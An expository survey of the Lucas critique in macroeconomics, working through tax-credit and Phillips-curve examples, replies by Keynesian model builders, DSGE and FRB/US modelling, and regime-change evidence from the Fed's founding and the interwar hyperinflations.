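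If a firm buys a machine for 100 and could have earned 14% on that money elsewhere, the machine has cost it 114 by the end of the year. If the machine loses 15% of its value to wear each year, it is then worth 85, so a year's use has cost 29. Lucas took both percentages from Hall and Jorgenson.

A permanent credit of 10% cuts the purchase price to 90, which amounts to 102.60 by the end of the year. It also lowers the value of used machines, since anyone can buy a new one for 90, so the firm's machine is worth only 76.50. The year's use costs 26.10, a saving of 2.90.

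If firms know the credit will last only this year, the machine still costs 102.60, but its value at the end of the year is back to 85, so the year's use costs 17.60. The saving is 11.40, almost four times the saving from a permanent credit at the same rate.

Lucas considered a credit that comes and goes. Let r be the return on money elsewhere, δ the rate of wear and ψ the rate of the credit. When the credit is off, it comes on the following year with probability q. When it is on, it stays on with probability p. Turning it on then lowers the cost of a year's use, per dollar of machine, by

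[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] × ψ

In his model, the amount of equipment firms want changes in proportion to this cost, so the ratio between two savings is also the ratio between their effects on investment. A tax on profits multiplies all the effects by the same factor, so it does not change the ratios.

| Credit, as firms understand it | q | p | Saving | Ratio to permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
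| Permanent once introduced | 0 | 1 | 0.29ψ | 1 |
| On and off in alternate years | 1 | 0 | 1.99ψ | 6.9 |
| Off for five years on average, on for one | 1/5 | 0 | 1.31ψ | 4.5 |

The last ratio is higher than the figure of almost four for a single temporary credit because firms hold back some purchases while the credit is off. They know it may return and reduce the value of equipment they buy now. Investment therefore starts from a lower level when the credit comes on.

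The ratios depend on the convenient assumption that firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas expected a more realistic delay to reduce the 4.5 somewhat, but he still thought the effect was likely to be several times what Hall and Jorgenson's method implied. In this example, the critique implies that a well-understood temporary credit is a powerful tool, although people often associate the critique with the view that governments cannot stabilise the economy.

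### The Phillips curve across eighteen countries

The Phillips curve example depends on sellers confusing general price rises with local ones. The same good is sold in many separate markets. Prices are measured in logarithms, so differences are roughly percentages, and the price in each market is the general price level plus a local deviation. Sellers want to produce more when their local price is high compared with prices elsewhere, but they observe only the local price and have to guess how much of any rise is general.

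From past experience, sellers expect a certain general price level, and their forecast errors have variance σ². The local deviations average zero and have variance τ². If the local price turns out higher than expected, the best guess attributes to local conditions the share of the surprise that such conditions usually account for:

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Sellers increase output by g times the part of the surprise they think is local. In the average market, the local deviation is zero, so the whole surprise is in fact general, but sellers cannot see this. Averaging over all markets gives

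output above normal = g × [τ² / (σ² + τ²)] × (price level − expected price level)

This is a Phillips curve. Its slope contains g, which depends on tastes and technology, and σ², which depends on how predictable the price level is under the current policy. Suppose local deviations have a standard deviation of 3%. If people's typical error in predicting the general price level is 1%, the factor is 9/10. If policy becomes erratic and the typical error grows to 9%, the factor falls to 9/90, or one tenth. Sellers have learned that a high price usually means inflation, so they hardly respond to it.

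The average inflation rate enters as well. Set g to 1 and the factor to 0.9, and suppose inflation varies randomly around 2%. The data will then obey

output above normal = 0.9 × inflation − 1.8

The constant reflects the 2% inflation that people expect. Once they expect 6%, the constant becomes −5.4, and the gain from permanent inflation disappears, as Friedman and Phelps had argued. If inflation persists from one year to the next, past inflation also enters the equation and produces the misleading sums of coefficients that Sargent had pointed out in 1971.

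Lucas had already tested the prediction about the slope in *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* (1973), using annual data for 18 countries from 1951 to 1967. For each country, he estimated what share of a change in total spending showed up in real output in the same year. The theory implies that this share should be small where spending is volatile. He could not simply check whether countries with high inflation produced more than normal on average, because he measured normal output by a fitted trend, and deviations from such a trend average zero.

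| Country | Average inflation (%) | Variance of spending growth | Share going into output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.9 | 0.00064 | 0.910 |
| West Germany | 2.6 | 0.00073 | 0.820 |
| United Kingdom | 3.4 | 0.00014 | 0.665 |
| Sweden | 3.6 | 0.00041 | 0.287 |
| Argentina | 22.0 | 0.01555 | 0.011 |
| Paraguay | 15.7 | 0.03450 | 0.022 |

When spending grew by an extra 1% in the United States, output rose by about 0.9% in the first year, but in Argentina and Paraguay the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Lucas wrote that the American trade-off looked favourable "as long as it remains unused".

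Nearly all of this striking contrast comes from two countries. Lucas admitted that his sample offered essentially two "points", the volatile pair and the other sixteen. Among the sixteen, the correlation between the variance and the share is only about −0.2. Sweden had steadier spending than the United States but a share less than a third as large. The equations also fitted worse than economists expected of annual data. *Output-inflation Trade-offs*, a later study of ten Latin American countries, strongly supported the predictions of Lucas's model, though a second method gave less conclusive results.

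High inflation is another possible explanation. Argentina and Paraguay had it as well as volatile spending, and it gives firms reason to revise their prices often. Extra spending would then raise prices quickly, even if no seller mistook general inflation for local demand. The slope would still depend on policy, so the critique of a fixed Phillips curve would hold even though Lucas's theory of the curve might be wrong.

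### Policies that people understand

All three calculations assume that people know the new policy. Households know that the payment is permanent, firms know how often the tax credit comes and goes, and sellers know how inflation behaves. The econometrician Franklin Fisher had objected that a government may be able to fool everyone some of the time, even if it cannot do so all the time. Lucas agreed, but he did not think this made the old equations reliable. If households misunderstand a policy, economists may have no idea how those households will revise their forecasts, but they still have no reason to assume that the forecasts will stay the same.

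Lucas concluded that when a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn about the change gradually and may at first see it only as more noise. Their behaviour will then change in ways that no present or future model can predict. When a government announces and explains a new rule, economists have some hope of predicting the response, provided that past data allow them to estimate θ(λ), the relation between behaviour and the policy rule. Policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will react therefore have to explain their policies to them.

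The effect of a new kind of policy is hard to predict even when policymakers intend to be open about it. To work out the effect of the American investment tax credit of 1962, an economist would need to know what rule firms believed governed it. Firms had no earlier credit from which to infer a rule, and Lucas thought the task might be impossible.

Lucas favoured rules because economists can evaluate them. He did not claim that they produce better results than discretion. He wrote that a gifted official deciding case by case might do better than any rule, but that nobody could establish this in advance by quantitative methods. A government that cares more about results than about evaluation could accept everything in the paper and still prefer discretion.

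### The model builders reply

Gordon (1976) published the first reply, *Can econometric policy evaluations be salvaged?*, immediately after Lucas's paper in the same volume. Most other replies took longer. In *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues examined the replies of the 1970s and 1980s and found that Keynesian model builders generally accepted Lucas's logic but disputed whether the effect was large enough to matter.

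Franco Modigliani told an interviewer that he had no objection in principle, since policy can obviously change the structure of an economy, but he objected to the specific beliefs that the new theories attributed to people. He thought very few people know what the money supply is or does, and that they would probably react much more to news of a tax cut than to an announcement about money growth. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud similarly held that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly, and that Lucas's small models had shown only a possibility. These objections are a good reason to expect θ to change more under some policies than under others. They answer Lucas better on the Phillips curve than on the tax examples, because firms read the tax code closely.

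Lawrence Klein, whose models were among Lucas's targets, offered a different remedy. He thought that economists who estimate a model using expectations generated by that same model never check whether people hold those expectations. He wanted to ask people what they expected and build equations to explain their answers. Goutsmedt and colleagues describe a 1974 version of the Wharton model that already included a survey of consumer sentiment and firms' reports of their investment plans. Surveys help with the difficulty in the previous section, where two theories of expectations fitted the same data equally well. But an equation that explains survey answers under the old policy may fail under a new one, so Klein would still have needed to know how answers change with the policy rule.

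Others tried to measure whether behaviour had changed. Blinder estimated how inflation depended on its own past values between 1955 and 1987 and found no statistically significant break. He concluded that Lucas's explanation could not account for the breakdown of the old Phillips curve. His result is weaker evidence than he claimed, because if the persistence of inflation did not change, people with rational expectations would have had no reason to change the weights they gave to past inflation. Lucas's theory therefore predicts stable weights too. Such a test may also miss a modest or gradual change.

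Robert Gordon and Stephen King looked for a change in policy as well as in behaviour. Using data for 1954–80, they found a break in the behaviour of money growth in early 1967 but none in their equation for inflation. This is a more direct challenge to Lucas, because the relation stayed the same even though policy apparently changed.

Olivier Blanchard studied the disinflation that began after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker tightened policy and announced that it would target the money supply. He took a Phillips curve from the DRI model, a large commercial forecasting model, and re-estimated it as post-1978 data became available. Its coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982. He also examined an equation linking long-term to short-term interest rates and found that expectations did appear to have changed. This contrast would make sense if bond traders, who lose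 money by ignoring the central bank, revise their forecasts sooner than people who negotiate wages.

Bennett McCallum defended the critique in 1984 against the evidence of a stable Phillips curve. He argued that people change their behaviour only if they believe the new policy will last, and that many may have doubted the Federal Reserve's resolve. Such doubt is plausible after more than a decade of rising inflation. But unless economists measure credibility separately, they can cite a lack of it to explain away any coefficient that stays constant.

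The model builders also had to explain why their models had predicted the 1970s so badly. In 1979 Lucas and Sargent called this an "econometric failure on a grand scale", because models of the late 1960s had implied that 4% inflation would keep unemployment at 4%. Klein answered with simulations of the Wharton model, in which an ordinary fiscal stimulus produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but a jump in food or fuel prices raised both. Otto Eckstein, who had helped to found the DRI model, simulated seven possible causes of the stagflation of 1969–74, including changes in monetary and fiscal policy. Only the energy crisis reproduced both high inflation and high unemployment.

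These simulations show that the models needed an energy sector. They tell us much less about the critique, because they keep behaviour fixed when policy changes and so cannot show the effects of a change in behaviour. Robert Solow, closing a conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in 1978, considered three possibilities, which Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* summarises. The new theorists might be right, the economy might have changed so much that little of the old approach could survive, or the models might need only modest repairs, such as supply shocks and adaptive expectations. He did not think the new theorists were right.

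Lucas and Stanley Fischer argued about the evidence in private letters, which Goutsmedt and colleagues quote. Fischer had written that someone should have demonstrated the critique's empirical importance instead of asserting it. Lucas replied in 1981 that there was a "mountain of evidence", and Fischer answered that the mountain consisted of examples. The following year Lucas separated the question of whether changes in θ seriously damage policy evaluation from the question of whether they were the main cause of the forecasting errors of the 1970s. He readily accepted that the big models might have other faults. Even if oil prices explained most of those errors, a government would still be wrong to expect permanent inflation to produce 4% unemployment.

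## Models built from preferences, technology and policy rules, 1977–2007

Economists needed to know θ(λ), the relation Lucas had identified between behaviour and the policy rule, but data from a single regime reveal only one point on it. Those who accepted his argument tried to derive the rest from theory. They described what people want and can do, assumed that neither changes with policy, and calculated how people would behave under an untried rule. They called the numbers that describe preferences and technology *deep parameters*.

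### From a decision to a prediction

The subsidy example is simple enough to show the whole procedure.

1. **Write down the decision problem.** Suppose that ordering y machines above the normal number earns a firm y times next year's subsidy, and that installing them disrupts production at a cost of y²/(2b). The firm chooses y to make the expected subsidy minus the cost as large as possible, which gives y = b × forecast of x(t+1). The number b is large when installation is cheap, so it describes technology.
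2. **Estimate the deep parameters.** Under the old rule, orders have a slope of 0.9 on the current subsidy, and the subsidy's own record gives ρ = 0.9. The slope equals bρ, so b = 1.
3. **Replace the policy rule.** Set ρ to 0.2.
4. **Solve for behaviour again.** Firms now forecast 0.2 times the current subsidy, so the slope is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, which is the true slope under the new rule.

The last step is much harder for a whole economy, because people have to forecast prices and incomes that depend on everyone else's decisions. The economist must find behaviour and forecasts that are consistent with each other, as they were when Muth's farmers forecast 80.

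The predicted slope of 0.2 depends on three assumptions:

- Firms know the new rule and believe the government will keep to it.
- They have rational expectations, so their forecasting weight falls to 0.2 as soon as the rule changes.
- The deep parameter b stays at 1, although later researchers found that some supposedly deep parameters had moved.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 why the first assumption is hard to meet. A government may announce the best available plan and later have good reason to abandon it. In the subsidy example, the government wants to promise a generous subsidy so that firms order machines this year. Once the machines are in place next year, it can save money by cancelling the subsidy. Firms that foresee this will not order, however clearly the government explains its plan. A model that takes the announced rule as given will wrongly predict that they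 do.

### Restrictions across equations

The second step used a number from the subsidy equation to interpret a number from the orders equation. This works because rational firms forecast with the same ρ that governs the subsidy, so the coefficients of the two equations must be consistent with each other. Economists call this requirement a *cross-equation restriction*. Hansen and Sargent (1979), in *Formulating and Estimating Dynamic Linear Rational Expectations Models*, derived a convenient formula for these restrictions in linear models.

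A formula is useful because firms usually look more than one year ahead. Suppose orders depend on the current subsidy and all later ones, with each year counting half as much as the year before:

y(t) = b × [x(t) + 0.5 × forecast of x(t+1) + 0.25 × forecast of x(t+2) + …]

If the subsidy follows the old type of rule, the forecasts are ρx(t), ρ²x(t) and so on, and the sum comes to

y(t) = b / (1 − 0.5ρ) × x(t)

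The slope is 1.82b when ρ is 0.9 and 1.11b when ρ is 0.2. This 39% fall is smaller than the 78% fall in the original example because the current subsidy now matters directly and its value does not depend on ρ.

With one coefficient in each equation, an economist can calculate b but cannot test the theory. A slightly richer policy rule makes a test possible. Suppose next year's subsidy depends on this year's with a weight of 0.6 and on last year's with a weight of 0.3, and firms again care only about next year's subsidy. Then their orders should depend on this year's subsidy with a coefficient of 0.6b and on last year's with a coefficient of 0.3b. Whatever b is, the first coefficient must be twice the second. If the estimated coefficients are 0.6 and 0.1, some part of the model is wrong.

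The test does not show what is wrong with a model. Firms may forecast badly, or they may forecast well but take two years to install a machine. For this reason, *Rationality, specification tests, and macroeconomic models*, which applies such tests to models by John Taylor and Sargent, recommends them as a routine part of model building, much like other specification checks.

A model that passes the test may still fail when policy changes, because it would also pass if firms used weights of 0.6 and 0.3 out of habit.

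### Estimating preferences without solving the model

Hansen and Sargent's approach requires the economist to specify how every relevant variable behaves, including policy. Another method requires only one condition that a sensible plan must satisfy, called an *Euler equation*.

Consider a household deciding whether to save one more dollar. It gives up a dollar's worth of consumption now and gets R dollars next year, where R is 1 plus the rate of return. If the household has already chosen the best plan, a small change in saving cannot make it better off, so the expected gain must equal the loss. With a common description of preferences, this means that

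expected value of [β × R × (consumption next year / consumption this year)^(−γ)] = 1

Here β measures patience, and γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a household grows richer. With β = 0.98, γ = 2 and consumption certain to grow by 2%, the equation holds when the return is about 6.2%. If the return were higher, the household would save more now and consume more later.

Robert Hall derived and tested an implication of a simpler version in 1978. If the return is constant and households plan well, last year's consumption already reflected everything they knew then, so none of that information should help to predict this year's change in consumption. He found that past income helped little, as the theory implied, but that past stock prices had some predictive power.

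Hansen and Singleton (1982), in *Generalized Instrumental Variables Estimation of Nonlinear Rational Expectations Models*, turned this reasoning into a general method. In any one year, surprises will make the expression in brackets differ from 1. But if households use their information well, these differences should have no systematic relation to anything they knew beforehand. They should average zero when multiplied by last year's return, for example. The economist picks the β and γ that bring many such averages as close to zero as possible. In a worked example by the software firm Estima, a constant and six past values each of consumption growth and returns supply 13 conditions for two unknowns. The other 11 serve as a test.

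This method suits Lucas's argument because the policy rule does not appear in the equation. A new tax rule may change both consumption and after-tax returns, but a household that plans well will still satisfy the equation, so an economist can combine data from several regimes. However, Hansen and Singleton's tests rejected the simple model, especially when a single pair of values for β and γ had to account for the returns on several assets. An economist who uses those values to evaluate a policy is relying on a description of preferences that failed these tests.

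Even a correct Euler equation is not enough to predict the effects of most policies, because it restricts how consumption grows but does not determine its level. Under Friedman's theory, for example, a household would cut its spending much more for a permanent tax surcharge than for a one-year surcharge like that of 1968. Its consumption would be steady afterwards in both cases, so both responses are consistent with the same Euler equation. To predict which will occur, the economist has to add the household's income and the tax rule, then solve the model.

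### An economy driven by productivity

In *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982), Kydland and Prescott solved a model of a whole economy. They added random changes in productivity to the standard theory of long-run growth, in which households divide their income between consumption and investment. In the model, when productivity is temporarily high, people work and invest more, and output rises above its trend.

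Two further assumptions made the fluctuations resemble actual business cycles. One was that new factories and equipment take several quarters to build, which spreads a burst of investment over time. The other was that people who have worked hard in the past value leisure more now, which makes them more willing to work long hours in good years and rest in bad ones.

Kydland and Prescott took most of their parameters from long-run averages and studies of households instead of fitting them to the fluctuations they wanted to explain, a method called *calibration*. They then compared the model with quarterly data for the post-war United States on how much each variable varied and how closely it moved with output. They thought the fit was good for such a simple model.

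Estimation gave less favourable results. *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations: Some New Evidence* (1985) fitted a very similar model by maximum likelihood, which selects the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The fitted model left much of the variation in investment in structures and equipment unexplained. It could also produce much of the variation in working hours without assuming that past leisure affects current preferences. A calibrated model can therefore reproduce the general pattern of business cycles even if some of its underlying preferences are wrong, but evaluating policy requires getting those preferences right.

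The model also assumes that markets always clear, meaning that everyone can buy or sell as much as they want at the going price. In 1978 Lucas and Sargent defended this assumption, together with self-interested behaviour, as a basic postulate of economics. In Uneasy Money's *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics*, David Glasner objects that self-interest describes how an individual chooses, whereas market clearing is the outcome of a process that economic theory has never properly described. He adds that, according to results from the early 1970s, sensible individual choices do not guarantee a single, stable equilibrium for the economy as a whole.

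This objection affects the fourth step. If an economy has several equilibria under the new rule, solving the model again does not give a single prediction. Model builders usually avoid the problem by assuming that all households behave like one representative household, which is convenient but hard to justify as realistic.

Kydland and Prescott's approach became the template for the *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model*, which derives the behaviour of the whole economy from the decisions of forward-looking households and firms facing random shocks. But their own model had no role for money, so it could not help a central bank choose its interest rate.

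### The three-equation New Keynesian model

In the 1990s, economists combined this framework with the older Keynesian idea that prices adjust slowly. The simplest version of the resulting New Keynesian model has three equations. Each variable is measured as a deviation from its normal level, and the *output gap* is the percentage difference between actual output and what the economy would produce if prices were fully flexible.

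The first equation describes demand:

output gap(t) = expected output gap(t+1) − s × [interest rate(t) − expected inflation(t+1)]

This is the household's Euler equation, applied to the whole economy. The term in brackets is the real interest rate, the return on saving after inflation. When it is high, people postpone spending, and s measures how willing they are to do so.

Next quarter's output gap depends in turn on the real interest rate in that quarter, so spending today depends on the whole expected path of interest rates. Suppose the annual real rate rises by one percentage point, which is 0.25 points per quarter, and s is 1. If people expect 90% of the increase to carry over from each quarter to the next, output falls by 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.5%. If they expect only 20% to carry over, output falls by about 0.3%. A statistician who relates output to the current interest rate will find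 a coefficient that combines s with the persistence of policy, as bρ did in the subsidy example.

The second equation is a Phillips curve:

inflation(t) = β × expected inflation(t+1) + κ × output gap(t) + cost shock(t)

The New Keynesian Phillips curve rests on a simplification by Guillermo Calvo, in which only a random fraction of firms can change their prices in any quarter. A firm that gets the chance knows that its new price may have to last for some time, so it considers future costs as well as present ones. The more often firms can change prices, the larger κ is, meaning that inflation responds more strongly to output. A cost shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, raises inflation at any given level of output.

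In Friedman's account, the curve shifted with the inflation that people had earlier expected for the current period. Here, inflation depends on what people now expect for the next period. If a central bank credibly promises lower inflation, firms will immediately raise prices by less, so inflation can fall without a long recession.

The third equation is the policy rule. A simple one is

interest rate(t) = φ × inflation(t)

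and central banks are usually assumed to respond to the output gap as well. In 1993 John Taylor proposed a rule of this type with φ = 1.5. It matters that φ is above 1. If the central bank raised the interest rate by less than the rise in inflation, an increase in expected inflation would lower the real interest rate. People would spend more, inflation would rise, and the expectation could fulfil itself. The model would then have many solutions and no way to tell which of them would occur.

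### Comparing rules instead of paths

Users of the older forecasting models compared policy paths, such as an interest rate of 5% or 6% for the next two years. But households that look ahead also need to know what the central bank will do after two years and how it would react if inflation were higher than expected. The economist therefore has to specify a rule that covers all these cases.

Suppose a cost shock adds one point to inflation and half of it remains each quarter. Let s be 1, κ be 0.1 and β be close enough to 1 to ignore the difference. Under a rule with φ = 1.5, inflation rises by 1.4 points and output falls by 2.9%. With φ = 3, inflation rises by 1 point and output falls by 5%. An economist who only plotted output against inflation would find a slope of −2 under the first rule and −5 under the second, even though the deep parameters are the same in both cases.

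Economists subject the model to many kinds of random shock and calculate how much inflation and output vary under each rule. Which rule is better depends on how much society dislikes each kind of instability. This method evaluates each rule as though it had always been in force and always would be. Christopher Sims objected that real policy seldom changes so cleanly. When Sargent and Sims shared the 2011 Nobel prize in economics, the University of Oslo (2011) associated Sargent's method with permanent changes in policy and Sims's with temporary ones.

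### Smets and Wouters estimate a full model

Three equations are too few to describe an actual economy in detail. Smets and Wouters (2007), in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles*, estimated a much larger DSGE model with 14 equations and seven kinds of shock. They used seven quarterly US series from 1966 to 2004, including output, wages, inflation and the interest rate. The economy in their model responds gradually because households get used to a level of consumption, firms find it costly to change the pace of investment, and wages as well as prices are slow to adjust.

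They estimated the model by Bayesian methods, starting with a plausible range for each parameter and revising it using the data. According to their estimates, firms keep a price unchanged for about nine months on average, and the central bank eventually raises its interest rate by about two percentage points for each extra percentage point of inflation.

The model forecast well. Smets and Wouters compared its forecasts for 1990–2004 with those of a *VAR* (vector autoregression), a set of equations that predicts each variable from past values of all of them, with little economic theory imposed. Three years ahead, the DSGE model's typical errors were 32% smaller than the VAR's for output and 74% smaller for inflation, although the VAR predicted the interest rate better over the next two quarters. The DSGE model's accuracy was important because many economists had thought that models derived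 from theory would fit the data too poorly for practical use. But, as Lucas had argued about the older models, good forecasts do not show that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

The data may also provide little information about some of the deep parameters. Smets and Wouters's final range for the parameter that governs labour supply is close to the range they started with, so the estimate mostly reflects their initial assumption. The estimate also depends on the rest of the model, falling from 1.92 to 0.25 when they made wages almost fully flexible.

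Smets and Wouters then carried out the third and fourth steps of the procedure. To find out why output and inflation had become much steadier after 1984, they estimated the model separately for 1966–79 and 1984–2004. They then simulated the later period, replacing one component at a time with its counterpart from the earlier period. The table gives the resulting standard deviations, in percentage points per quarter.

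| Model of 1984–2004 | Output growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| With the policy rule of 1966–79 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| With the structural parameters of 1966–79 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| With the shocks of 1966–79 | 1.21 | 1.30 |

Bringing back the old policy rule makes little difference, but inflation becomes almost four times as variable when the old shocks return. On this evidence, the economy became steadier mainly because it happened to face smaller shocks.

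The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The two estimated rules are similar, with a response to inflation of 1.65 in the first period and 1.77 in the second, so exchanging them reveals little about the effect of a large change in policy. The shocks may also depend on policy. The model treats unexplained increases in firms' profit margins as random, but if firms raised prices in the 1970s partly because they distrusted the central bank, a better rule would have made these "shocks" smaller. Smets and Wouters left open whether policy had helped to reduce the shocks.

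Their estimates for the whole period assume a single policy rule from 1966 to 2004, with a fixed inflation target. The model therefore attributes much of the recession of the early 1980s to monetary policy shocks, meaning random departures from the rule. Many people at the time would have seen Volcker's disinflation as a new rule, which is the kind of change the model was supposed to handle.

### Two kinds of expectations at the Federal Reserve

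Central banks adopted these models, though not always as their main tool. Whelan (2016), in *The Smets-Wouters Model*, notes that the European Central Bank and others have used models of this type for policy analysis. The Federal Reserve's staff have two DSGE models, EDO and SIGMA, but have relied more on FRB/US, a larger and less uniform model. They introduced it in 1996 to replace the MPS model, a descendant of the forecasting models that Lucas had criticised. Herbst (2018), in *Macro Modeling at the FRB*, described FRB/US as still the Board's main macroeconomic model, whose uses included forecasting, analysing alternative scenarios, searching for the best monetary policy and running stress tests.

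Most equations in the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model describe firms and households that plan ahead, with explicit terms for their expectations. *A Guide to FRB/US* (1996) reported that tests mostly did not reject the restrictions implied by rational expectations. But the model's builders let the data shape its structure more than is typical in a DSGE model. For example, some households in the model spend all their income each quarter, and many others effectively plan only about five years ahead.

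Users can choose how people in the model form expectations. With *VAR-based expectations*, people forecast from average historical relations between a few variables, such as inflation, the output gap and the interest rate. Their forecasting habits stay fixed when policy changes, as in the older models. With *model-consistent expectations*, people's forecasts match the model's own results under the simulated policy, so they adapt fully when policy changes.

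In *The FRB/US Model*, Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014) compared the two by raising the interest rate one percentage point and then letting a policy rule bring it back down.

| Largest effect, in percentage points | VAR-based | Model-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Output gap | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Inflation | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Expected real interest rate over five years | +0.5 | +0.2 |

The same rise in the interest rate has about four times the effect on output and inflation when people rely on history. Historically, interest rates tended to stay high for longer than they do under the simulated rule. People with VAR-based expectations therefore think the increase will last and cut their spending by more. This is the error Lucas described, though here it may be realistic, since people who have not yet noticed a new rule will make it too. After a permanent rise in productivity, the two options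 give broadly similar results.

Model-consistent expectations are demanding in other ways. The Federal Reserve's *Technical Q&As* explain that people in such a simulation normally know all future shocks, unless the user reruns it each time a new shock arrives. For reliable results in a given period, the user also has to continue the simulation for at least another 150 quarters, almost 38 years, under policies that return the economy to a steady state. This rules out fixing the interest rate for ever.

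Users can give investors model-consistent expectations while leaving households with VAR-based ones. Blanchard's contrast between the bond market and the Phillips curve during the Volcker disinflation offers some support for this combination.

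## Relations estimated before and after known changes of regime

The Federal Reserve's two ways of modelling expectations give effects that differ by a factor of four, and economists cannot tell from a single regime's data which is more accurate. They have therefore looked for dates when policy clearly changed and estimated the same relation before and after, to see whether it moved in the direction Lucas's argument implies, how far, and how soon. The main difficulty is that wars, oil shocks and financial panics tend to occur around the same dates.

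### The founding of the Federal Reserve

Between 1836 and 1914 the United States had no central bank, and interest rates varied with the harvest. Farmers and dealers needed money in the autumn to move the crops, so short-term rates in New York were usually about two percentage points higher in November than in July. The Federal Reserve opened on 16 November 1914, and one of its main tasks was to supply credit when demand was high. The seasonal swing then largely disappeared, and rates that rose now tended to stay high.

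In *The Adjustment of Expectations to a Change in Regime*, Mankiw, Miron and Weil (1987) examined how the change of regime affected the relation between interest rates on six-month and three-month loans in New York. Large forecasting models used equations for such relations to predict how the central bank's actions would affect longer-term rates.

Someone who lends for six months gives up the chance to lend for three months and then for another three. The six-month rate should therefore be close to the average of today's three-month rate and the three-month rate that people expect three months from now. If a fraction ρ of any unusual rise in the short rate survives each month, ρ³ of it survives three months, and the six-month rate should move by

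(1 + ρ³) / 2

for each point on the three-month rate. With ρ = 0.75, this slope is 0.71. If rises last indefinitely, ρ is 1 and so is the slope. The slope depends on policy in the same way as bρ did in the subsidy example.

| Slope of six-month on three-month rate | 1890–1910 | 1920–33 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the behaviour of the three-month rate | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Estimated | 0.47 | 0.93 |

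The estimated slope roughly doubled, so a forecaster using the old equation in the 1920s would have expected about half the actual response. The slope changed in the direction Lucas predicted, but its level in the early period did not match the prediction. A formal test rejected the cross-equation restriction for 1890–1910 but not for 1920–33. Mankiw and colleagues attribute the early mismatch to the extra return that lenders required on longer loans, which seems to have fallen when the short rate was high.

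Bad data may be part of the reason. A New York usury law capped the rate on these loans at 6%, and in panics the newspapers often reported the legal maximum when nobody was lending at that rate. In the first days of January 1908, the recorded three-month rate was 10% while the six-month rate was at the 6% limit. A rate at its cap cannot rise, so months like this lower the estimated slope regardless of what lenders expected.

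Kool and Thornton (2000), in *A Note On The Expectations Hypothesis At The Founding Of The Fed*, showed how much a few such months can affect an estimate. They re-examined a different result, from Mankiw and Miron's (1986) *The Changing Behavior of the Term Structure of Interest Rates*, which found that the gap between long and short rates predicted later short rates much better before 1915 than afterwards. When Kool and Thornton left out three months of the panic of 1907–08, the share of the variation that the gap explained fell by nearly half, to about 20%. Mankiw and colleagues had doubted that measurement error was large, because the sources usually quoted rates within a quarter of a point. But Kool and Thornton reported that the quoted range was sometimes four points wide near the legal ceiling. The true change in the slope may therefore be smaller than the estimated change from 0.47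 to 0.93.

Mankiw and colleagues let the data choose the month in which each relation changed. The likely dates ran from December 1914 to March 1915 for the behaviour of the three-month rate, and from October 1914 to January 1915 for the link between the two rates. When they allowed for gradual change, their best estimate was that half of the adjustment in the link took one month, and six months or more was very unlikely. Lenders could not have estimated a new value of ρ from so little data, so they must have worked out from the announcements what the new institution would do. Congress had passed the law in December 1913, and on the day the banks opened, the *New York Times* wrote of an era in which "old statistics do not count".

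Truman Clark raised a serious objection in 1986. Seasonal swings in interest rates also faded in Britain, France and Germany, which a new American institution seems unlikely to have caused. Most countries had stopped converting their currencies into gold when war broke out in August 1914, and Clark thought the end of the gold standard was the better explanation.

Barsky, Mankiw and colleagues (1987), in *The Worldwide Change in the Behavior of Interest Rates and Prices*, argued that under the gold standard, a central bank that held its interest rate down every autumn would lose gold to other countries, so no bank would do much of this alone. Once the last major economy had a central bank, they could all ease credit together without gold having to move. The paper also reports that the old pattern did not return under the Bretton Woods system, when governments again fixed exchange rates from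 the 1940s to the early 1970s, as it should have if fixed rates had caused it. Interest rates were also about as persistent after that system collapsed as before.

The dating evidence is thin because it depends on a single fall in the three-month rate, from 6% in November 1914 to just over 4% in December. Mankiw and colleagues could not distinguish the two causes without that month. Paolo Angelini later questioned whether the founding of the Fed had changed the behaviour of short rates at all. Mankiw, Miron and Weil (1994) replied in *The Founding of the Fed and the Behavior of Interest-Rates* that his test was too weak to detect a change.

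For the Lucas critique, who the lenders were matters more than whether the Federal Reserve or the end of the gold standard changed the short rate, since lenders had reason to revise their forecasts either way. The lenders were a small group of New York financiers, and a well-informed few could have moved the market price even if the rest had noticed nothing. The Federal Reserve had also announced that it would steady interest rates, which were what the lenders needed to forecast. A worker trying to guess how a new central bank will affect wages has a much harder problem.

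### The ends of four hyperinflations

Thomas Sargent's *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (1982) dealt with wages and jobs. At the time, many American economists thought that inflation had its own momentum and that stopping it would cause a ruinous loss of output. In 1978 Arthur Okun had collected estimates from several Phillips curves and found that reducing inflation by one percentage point would mean losing about 10% of a year's national output. Sargent replied that these curves described people who had good reason to expect inflation to continue. If a government changed its policy in a way that people could see and believe, the momentum might vanish.

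Thomas Sargent's evidence came from Austria, Hungary, Germany and Poland after the First World War. All four governments had been printing money to cover large deficits. In Germany, prices rose about ten-billionfold between August 1922 and November 1923, then stopped rising within weeks. Inflation also stopped abruptly in Austria in September 1922 and in Poland and Hungary in early 1924. Each government had created a central bank that could refuse to lend to it, and had taken steps towards balancing its budget. Germany, for instance, ordered that the number of government employees be cut by a quarter.

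The relation between money and prices also changed. During the inflations, prices had risen faster than the quantity of banknotes, because people spent money before it lost its value. Once the inflations ended, people were willing to hold money again. Austria's note circulation grew about sixfold between August 1922 and the end of 1924, while prices rose very little by comparison. An economist who had fitted a curve to the earlier years would have predicted another large inflation.

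Sargent thought the losses of output and employment from stabilizing prices were modest, at least compared with what Phillips curves implied. He acknowledged that unemployment rose in Austria. He judged 1924 a poor year for German business, but much better than 1923.

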